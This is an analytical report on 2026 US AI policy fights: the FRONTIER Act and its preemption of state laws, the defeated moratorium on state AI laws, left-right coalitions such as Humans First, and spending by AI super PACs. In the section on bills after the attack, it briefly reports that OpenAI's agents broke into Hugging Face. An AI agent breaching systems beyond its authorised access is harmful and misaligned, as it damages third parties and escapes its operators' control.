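The rule of endorsing only bipartisan bills makes more sense in Congress, where most bills need 60 Senate votes, than in a state where one party can pass a law alone. California would not have SB 53 if its supporters had waited for Republicans to lead it. The rule also gives each party a veto over what a group may endorse, and it does not cover bills that start with a sponsor from each party and then lose one.

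### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Two more members of each party supported it: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

The draft offered safety advocates federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for limits on state laws. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance with those plans every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems, and that violations could have cost $1 million a day.

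In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the states' frontier safety laws. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

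Trahan explained the trade in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*: "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She said a bill that overrode state laws without such a standard would be a moratorium, and she would not sign it. She also said that she and Obernolte had not begun their negotiations with preemption, and that the expiry date was meant to make Congress come back and check whether the law was working, which it had never had to do with Section 230.

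The software and technology trade groups BSA and ITI supported the draft. Industry's main argument for a single national rule is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that joined the debate later, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

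The opposition was much broader and included the AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by existing state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's bipartisan sponsorship and its attention to loss of control, but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June predicting that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court.

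The sponsors also lacked support from the leaders of either party. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. The co-chairs of the House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". They included Lieu, who had led a bipartisan task force study with Obernolte but still did not accept his terms on preemption.

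### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

As a single bill, the draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. The sponsors split it into 11 bills. In July, the Science Committee approved the bills sent to it. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to Energy and Commerce. The sponsors' summary of that bill does not mention the $100 million a year that the draft would have given the Commerce Department's testing center, so that money probably moved to one of the other bills.

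Seven weeks of comments had changed the text considerably, and the new version classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer counts as large if it has trained a frontier model, has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This would cover a laboratory with high spending and modest sales, which the draft would not have covered. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures continuously.

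If that organization found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would give developers some protection against improvised orders.

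The limits on states also narrowed, covering only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy.

The revisions persuaded some critics of the draft. Public Knowledge had opposed it because its preemption clause was too broad, but had offered to work with the sponsors. It backed the bill after they narrowed the clause, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *What They're Saying*, also from Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". In the same document, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, calls it meaningfully better than the draft. A sponsor's press office chooses quotations that help the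 bill, but several of these include criticism. For instance, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

ARI made the same point more sharply. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson credited the sponsors with fixing some problems but warned that the limits on states would start at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the licensing rules, so a gap would exist even if everything went to plan. Carson also objected that a developer could release a dangerous model if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. ARI added in its announcement that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

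Accounts differ on how long the limits on states would last. Carson said the July bill had no expiry date, and the sponsors' summary does not mention one. In December Keith still described the bill as having a three-year provision, which was in the June draft. If Carson is right, the sponsors narrowed the clause but made it permanent, and a state legislator might reasonably prefer the June version.

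### The bills that followed the Hugging Face attack

The FRONTIER Act came out on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Houchin used the attack to argue for the bill, saying that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. His bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

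Staff could hardly have written these bills in a few days, and most of the FRONTIER Act was based on a draft that was already public. The attack drew attention to text the sponsors had ready, which is how Green-Lowe had hoped to use a crisis.

The House also added an AI incident reporting program to its version of the annual defense bill. The program would protect whistleblowers but cover only the Defense Department. The House passed the bill by just 216 to 212, but a modest provision in this annual bill may still have a better chance than a stronger one that needs its own vote. A group could ask for the same reporting terms in the defense bill and a standalone bill, and accept whichever passes first.

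### Whether it was worth saying no

Anton Leicht, who liked the June draft, thinks that safety groups rejected it too forcefully. In *The Flood*, he argues that they were betting on a better offer later and were tied to allies who would never trade state laws for frontier rules. ARI's ads in Trahan's district had started days before the draft came out. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions, and one closed with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He fears that other legislators will see what happened to Trahan and not propose compromises of their own.

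The ads were a harsh way to treat a possible ally, and the draft would have left states free to regulate AI products after release. But the offer improved. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July, and Trahan's November version would spare stronger state laws. Nobody can say how much the ads contributed, since the Hugging Face attack and the midterms also strengthened Trahan's position. Public Knowledge got its main change by opposing the draft while working with its sponsors, without attacking them on television. Leicht himself doubted that the draft would have passed, so the groups may have given up little by refusing it.

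The better text now risks having support from only one party. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, but he had not accepted Trahan's changes by the start of December. If he leaves, a group that follows Green-Lowe's rule could not endorse the version it prefers. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January must also start again in the new Congress, with a new number and list of sponsors.

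Trahan had still not released the full text by the end of November, so a group has good reason to wait before endorsing it. Broadband Breakfast asks who decides whether a state law is "more protective", and the text will have to specify this. If judges decide case by case, companies could challenge each state law, and the states might not know for years which of their rules had survived. A group could offer both offices a clause that lists the surviving laws by name. It should also ask Franklin and Houchin, the other two Republican sponsors of the July bill, whether they will be back in January and what they would need to stay.

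## Building left-right coalitions

The FRONTIER Act began as a centrist deal in which Obernolte and Trahan each made concessions and backed the same text. Members of a left-right coalition have less to agree on, because they need to share only a single demand and can have different reasons for it. For example, a pastor who thinks chatbots corrupt children and a union that fears for jobs can ask a senator for the same vote.

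Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation calls these alliances "horseshoe" coalitions, after the idea that the two ends of the political spectrum nearly meet. In NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, he expected AI to produce more of them, with antitrust campaigners and center-left critics of technology companies joining social conservatives and America First populists.

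### The fight over a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general wrote to oppose the clause that month. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter asking Congress to drop it. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to both Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium* and the letter's organizers. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator from South Dakota.

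People could support the letter for different reasons. Guffey asked whether the Constitution let Congress take away a state's right to protect its citizens. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* called it laughable to take a ten-year break from regulating a technology that was getting more powerful by the day.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz had to get the clause past the Byrd rule, which limits unrelated provisions in budget bills. He tied it to federal money for AI and broadband, so states that wanted the money would have to suspend their AI laws. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. Advocacy groups warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, not just of the $500 million in new funding. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported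 that seventeen Republican governors also opposed the clause.

Marsha Blackburn, the clause's most outspoken Republican critic, then agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some state laws. Critics found a loophole through which states could still have lost an exempted law if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Advocacy groups told Blackburn's side that Tennessee could therefore lose its protections for children and artists.

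The rest of the pressure came from conservative media. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes the activist Mike Davis phoning Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. on the last Monday of the fight. On Bannon's show, Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolists. According to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, Davis said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

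Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole clause. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell praising state consumer protection laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, celebrated with "This is how you take on big tech!", according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

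The margin exaggerates the coalition's strength. The real contest had been for Blackburn's support, and once Cruz had lost, he too voted to remove the clause. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the entire budget bill.

### What the safety groups added

The coalition's announcement, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, lists Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Mothers Against Media Addiction, Common Sense and the Transparency Coalition among the organizers of the state legislators' letter. Finding signers in every state takes work, and the almost exact party balance suggests that the organizers planned for it.

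The list of names was also useful when supporters of a moratorium tried again in November 2025, through the annual defense bill. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited the 260 legislators as evidence of broad opposition. Attorneys general from both parties also wrote again, warning about scams and AI tools that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). No moratorium became law, but in December Trump acted without Congress by signing his order against state AI laws.

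The danger that most concerns the safety groups played little part in the July victory. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do with" its author's main worries. The post also repeats a claim that Bannon's show persuaded Blackburn to drop the deal. The safety groups probably made the opposition larger and better organized, while concern for children, artists and states' rights did more to persuade Republicans. None of these allies had promised to support rules for frontier models afterward.

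### Joint declarations

The Future of Life Institute has since tried to get the same kinds of opponents to agree on what they want as well as what they reject. It held a three-day conference in New Orleans starting on 26 January 2026, according to its agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people came and that none knew who the other guests were until they walked into the room. Union representatives sat next to church leaders and conservative academics. The institute deliberately left out AI companies because one of its directors had noticed that corporate guests came to dominate such events.

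*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. At least 94 percent of the people in New Orleans had approved each of its positions. The declaration's website displays the logos of 42 organizations. The labor signers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Some accounts list the AFL-CIO itself, but the institute is a separate body. The religious signers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association.

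On the right, the Institute for Family Studies signed the declaration, but the best-known populist supporters were individuals such as Bannon and Glenn Beck. Progressive organizations such as Public Citizen, Common Cause and Progressive Democrats of America are easier to find on the list. A Republican senator's aide who counts the organizations might therefore take the declaration for a left-wing document with a few famous conservative signatories.

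Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, told Nguyen that her union alone could perhaps have pushed for child safety, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some conservatives joined it. In a February poll by the institute and Tavern Research, between 69 and 80 percent of voters supported the declaration's principles. The principles attract such majorities partly because they leave out costs and enforcement, which a bill would have to settle.

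Allies also let a safety group reach people who do not share its main fear. The public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships, according to Seismic Foundation research reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Allies on the left and right talk about those other concerns in terms that would put off each other's audiences. Ekō, a progressive campaign group, asks people in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) to sign the declaration to stop billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who took part in the New Orleans conference, told a hard-right audience in Dallas that data centers were incubating "algorithmic immigrants" (Smith, *AI loses a Dallas debate*, 2026).

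At the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, two members of Congress from neighboring Texas districts each explained their concerns about AI. Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Chip Roy, a Republican, talked about unemployment, the dignity of work and his belief that God gave people dominion over the planet, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). Roy did not commit to Casar's ban in his reported remarks.

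### Humans First

Humans First tried to bring the left and right into one organization. Allen told Transformer, for *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he began discussing the group in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader, led its right wing. Kremer had helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had recommended her.

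In March, Humans First held a town hall in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that close to 75 people attended, from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists. Spitfire News, which was also there, described a much less balanced evening, with the right wing hardly visible. The audience seemed to lean liberal, and all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organizing. One was Jeremy Ornstein, a former organizer for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. Allen, who had voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak. A town hall in Florida might have looked different.

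The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their large investors. The organizers also supported Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which would have barred children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's permission. Nearly everyone at the church raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. Yet Spitfire News pointed out that the Florida bill would probably have made adults upload identity documents to prove their age. It also noted that officials like Governor Ron DeSantis would enforce such laws, so progressives could help pass one and then have little say in how it worked.

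Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared an essay on X that attacked Humans First as a front for effective altruists. His post got more than 21 million views, and Musk called the essay "troubling". A month after the meeting, the group announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer in charge.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right used different words and worked in completely different ways. She told Transformer that trust was a second reason, because her supporters had wanted Trump and McCoy's had not, and she could accomplish nothing if her own people stopped trusting her. Transformer thought the attacks from the right had also played a significant role. That fits with Kremer's concern about trust, since the critics were attacking the ties that could cause her supporters to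 lose trust in her.

Allen left because he wanted a group that belonged to neither party. McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organization before leaving too.

On 15 May, the new group Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 people. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, and compared such systems to nuclear technology and aviation, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Bannon and Steinhauser signed the letter. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, and about three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

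Trump's order of 2 June kept testing voluntary, so the signers did not get their main demand. An unnamed source claimed in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in Humans First had any access to the White House or influence there. The administration had reason to play down a critic from its own side, but the June order is consistent with the claim.

The right kept attacking Humans First even after it became openly conservative. The group planned protests against data centers in at least 13 places on 18 July, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused it of using a left-wing network to organize them. Progressives who were thinking of joining the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, emailed the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, to ask what else Humans First stood for. Spaziani did not learn until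 the day of the protest that Kremer had helped organize the 6 January rally.

In October the group published a platform with proposals that went beyond AI safety, as Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. McCoy's former wing would probably not endorse the visa restrictions.

### The astroturf charge

The essay Sacks shared, Jordan Schachtel's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* in The Dossier, argues that effective altruists built a fake grassroots movement to sell AI regulation to conservatives. Schachtel points out that the group's website did not name the Center for AI Safety employees who had founded it. He infers from this and the center's funding that the real aim is to control what AI systems may say.

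The record supports the part about the group's origins. Ornstein told NBC News that the center had incubated Humans First and given it an initial loan. When Transformer reported on the July protests, Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not disclose the amount. The group did not answer a question about other funders. The center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, by early 2024. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient is also its own main funder, which makes its reporting on the loan more credible.

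Neither Transformer nor Schachtel identifies a grant from Dustin Moskovitz's organizations to Humans First itself. The Washington Examiner traced "its early funding" to Open Philanthropy, but "its" could refer to the center rather than Humans First.

Kremer denied that the group had taken money from Moskovitz. She added that he had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had become independent before she joined. Her denial may well be true, but it does not address the loan, which still linked the group to the center months after she became chair. The center replied on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", although it had accepted millions of dollars from the movement's largest donor.

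Schachtel's inference about censorship is much weaker. The May letter concerns biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets, and addressing these does not require a rule on political speech. Schachtel also suggests that the founders recruited Allen to give the group conservative cover. But Allen had worked on AI for years, and by May 2025 he was already summarizing his views as "Humans First", before the talks with the center that he describes.

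The astroturf label partly fits the early Humans First. Its organizers told reporters about the center when asked, but the public still does not know how much the center lent. The label fits the July protests poorly. In Kenilworth, more than 30 people marched through rain and wildfire smoke against a local data center, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

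### How to keep opponents together

The moratorium campaign had one demand, and everyone could see whether the Senate had met it. A group planning a similar campaign should write its demand in one sentence and ask each camp how it wants officials to enforce it. Humans First could have discovered the conflict over age checks that way before it endorsed the Florida bill.

Opponents can unite against a clause more easily than they can agree on a replacement. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that there was room to debate overriding a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. He could still work with people who rejected any preemption, because the lawmakers' letter did not address whether such a framework should override some state laws. The Great American AI Act raised that question a year later, and Carson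 opposed the deal. Anton Leicht's complaint that safety groups had tied themselves to allies who would never trade away state laws is therefore a fair warning, even if refusing that draft was right. A group should tell its partners before the campaign which compromises it might accept later.

It makes sense for each camp to address its own side. Davis could talk about monopolists on Bannon's show while Cantwell talked about consumer protection, and neither had to defend the other. Under the Humans First name, Kremer had to answer for McCoy's politics, and Spaziani later had to answer for Kremer's. Signers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration kept their own names, staff and donors, so one of them could leave without breaking up the others' organizations. One failed group is weak evidence against shared brands, especially because the attacks continued after the split. But two organizations with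 separate staff could have run the same campaign against AI money without first trusting each other.

Separate organizations still need to be open about money. If the Center for AI Safety had published the size and terms of its loan when Humans First launched, Schachtel would have had less to expose, though he would still have objected to the lender. The conservative half would also have been in a stronger position if it had had its own conservative donors from the start. Kremer was still looking for money in May, after the attacks had begun.

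Casar is considering a similar alliance with libertarian Republicans in the House. Axios reports that he wants to close the loopholes that let data brokers collect Americans' information through corporations. The two factions have worked together on surveillance before, and they can ask for this change without founding a new institution.

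## Election spending on both parties

An alliance like the one Casar has in mind lasts only as long as its members keep their seats, and two networks of super PACs now spend heavily to influence who wins them. Leading the Future, which sides with the industry, started in August 2025. Public First started a few months later to oppose it.

### Two networks with the same design

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
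|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
| Super PAC for Republicans | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Nonprofit that can keep its donors private | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million, which may not go to elections | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each |
| Spending on 2026 congressional primaries | About $23.3 million | $27.4 million |
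| Spending on the general election by 26 October | $1.1 million | $7.4 million |

Federal law requires a super PAC's ad to name the committee that paid for it. A Republican in Texas who sees an ad from American Mission would not learn from it that the same donors are helping Democrats in New York. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by mid-March, Leading the Future had spent money in Texas only on Republicans. Separate committees also protect primary candidates, whose opponents would want to link them to a group that supports the other party. Reporters quickly worked out which committees belonged together, but few voters read campaign filings.

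Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, as HR NEWS explains. Fairshake builds up a very large reserve, then spends it against candidates who want strict rules and for friendly candidates in both parties, so that other politicians notice. Molly White, who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, made a similar point about the AI networks in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She said one junior member would have little influence on AI law, so a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates.

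The ads rarely mention AI. The Los Angeles Times described one that quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported. Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, for standing up to drug companies. The ads are meant to win votes, and most voters care more about living costs than about AI. Leading the Future also has to avoid reminding voters of the AI industry, which many of them distrust.

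Generic ads have a drawback for a safety group. If an ad about Trump's praise helps a candidate win, the victory gives neither the candidate nor the colleagues the group hoped to influence any reason to think that AI safeguards are popular.

### Who pays

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main super PAC reported less in its filings, with $50.3 million raised in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. This matches the total of just over $75 million that WYSU (2026) reported in June. Affiliates may have raised some of the difference, and some may have been promised but not yet received, since a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed".

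Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million in February and announced another $20 million on 21 July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the company's share at half. But if the $80 million did not include the July gift, the total was at least $100 million and Anthropic's share was at most 40 percent. Anthropic is by far the largest known donor, but these figures do not show that it gave a majority.

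Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift may be used to influence an election. Early coverage missed this condition. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back candidates. The condition also leaves open who pays for the super PACs. In May, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, by the creator of an online spending guide, pointed out that nobody had disclosed this. That month, Dario Amodei personally gave the Public First super PAC $1 million, which it may spend on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). His donation covers only a small part of the total.

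The condition is also less strict in practice than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a network's research and public education, that frees other donors' money for elections.

### Why the reported totals differ

| Reported sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits by late September, whether or not the groups had spent the money |
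| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| More than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future | Each network's midterm spending, as reported after the election |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on congressional primaries |

The largest sum comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The $79 million is White's count, cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The smallest sum has the best evidence, because Sledge took it from FEC records for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

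Leading the Future spent $27.38 million of the primary total, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First spent the remaining $23.3 million or so. Including general election spending by 26 October, Leading the Future had spent about $34.8 million and Public First about $24.4 million.

Public First's figure of $63 million is almost $39 million higher than that. Spending in the last week and the $3 million that Public First gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress may each explain part of the difference. The rest may be issue advertising and other work by its nonprofit. If so, Public First may be counting as midterm spending some of the money that Anthropic gave on condition that it not be used to influence elections. A published breakdown would show what the $63 million includes.

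The gap for Leading the Future is about $19 million. The group spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, and counts of congressional spending exclude state races. Stan reports that the group's general election spending also rose to about $10 million by the end.

### What the win rates mean

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported (59 percent) won. Leading the Future's candidates had won 41 of 48 races (85 percent), with two still uncalled. Winning both would bring its rate to 90 percent.

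Leading the Future supported many candidates who were almost certain to win anyway, so these numbers do not show that it is better at winning elections. Suppose that neither network changed any votes, that candidates in safe seats win 95 percent of the time, and that candidates in close races win half the time. A network with 40 safe candidates and 8 in close races would average about 42 winners out of 48, and one with 5 safe candidates and 12 in close races would average about 11 out of 17. The mix of seats is invented, but it produces nearly the real results even though the money has no effect.

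Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future was more active in the autumn, but even there only 31 percent of the $7.4 million went to competitive races.

Money is more likely to matter in a contested primary for a safe seat, because the winner will almost certainly go to Congress. Fox News reported that Leading the Future looked for such primaries. By July its candidates had won 25 of 26 completed primaries, and Public First's had won 10 of 11, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. The two records are close, but they include incumbents who faced little danger.

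Counting races won also hides expensive defeats. White's *Election results* covers spending by technology super PACs, including those of the crypto industry, in primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but they spent 28 percent of their money on the losing side.

Candidates who win with a group's help may still not vote the way it wants. Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received more of the network's help than most, called after his election for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids".

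### Results by party

Leading the Future divided its primary money fairly evenly between the parties. Federal filings through 26 October show about $10.2 million supporting 21 Republicans, $9.1 million supporting 14 Democrats and $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores. Some party totals are misleading because they include the spending against Bores. In June, Futurism reported that Think Big had spent $14.1 million "on Democrats", but more than half of that was probably spent opposing him.

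Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest November races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost to Democrats. Fox News had called Flint's district reliably Republican. Public First's Republican arm also supported several losing candidates.

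Democrats backed by either network did better. Public First helped elect Wiener, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law as a state legislator. Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz of Florida in his primary, and he kept his seat.

The published win counts are not broken down by party, and separate win rates would mostly reflect the national swing. *US midterms*, in The Straits Times, points out that the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. Republican losses on both sides of the AI fight fit that pattern better than they fit a voters' judgment on either network.

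### Alex Bores in New York

The retirement of Representative Jerry Nadler opened a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made Bores its first target because he had written the RAISE Act. In its ads, the group attacked him for his support from technology billionaires and did not defend light regulation. Those billionaires included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in a 2022 state race. In one ad, the group asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

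Public First answered with ads that praised Bores for writing the law. This was one of the few times either network made AI the subject of its ads. A separate super PAC, Dream NYC, also helped him. Its two biggest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both worked on AI safety.

Estimates of how much Bores's supporters spent vary. Totals based on FEC data put the Public First network's spending at about $13.2 million, while Bloomberg put it at $15 million. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported nearly $19 million, but that total covers three super PACs. All three figures are well above the roughly $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against him.

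On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, by 39.1 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted. Lasher had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. The attack ads could have accounted for the margin of about four points, but so could any of Lasher's other advantages.

Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, but did not gain an ally in Congress, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Brad Carson, who leads Public First with Chris Stewart, told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat". Bores argued that the ads had drawn more attention to AI. His claim has some support, since Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the time of the primary, and Brockman's employees objected to the next gift he made after it.

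It is harder to tell whether the race frightened other candidates. Leicht wrote in July that prominent industry spending had led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. But by November, dozens of Democrats had won after campaigning against technology companies. If the attack on Bores silenced anyone, the effect seems to have faded as voters grew angrier about data centers and AI incidents.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

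Trump had picked Senator Darline Graham to run in South Carolina, which he carried by 18 points in 2024. In September, Leading the Future announced that it would spend $2 million on Republican Senate candidates there and in three other states. The spending grew as Graham's seat began to look vulnerable. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, together spent $4.8 million on her.

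Bloomberg reports more than $4.1 million, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports over $2 million. The $2 million figure covers only American Mission, while the $4.1 million figure may come from an earlier set of filings.

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. Carson said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

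One race cannot prove that. Democrats also won in other states that had seemed out of reach, including Texas. The network put in most of its money because Graham was already in trouble, so her defeat does not show that the ads hurt her either. The race does show that $4.8 million was not enough to save a Republican in a year like 2026, even in a conservative state.

### Whether the money makes a safety group look partisan or self-interested

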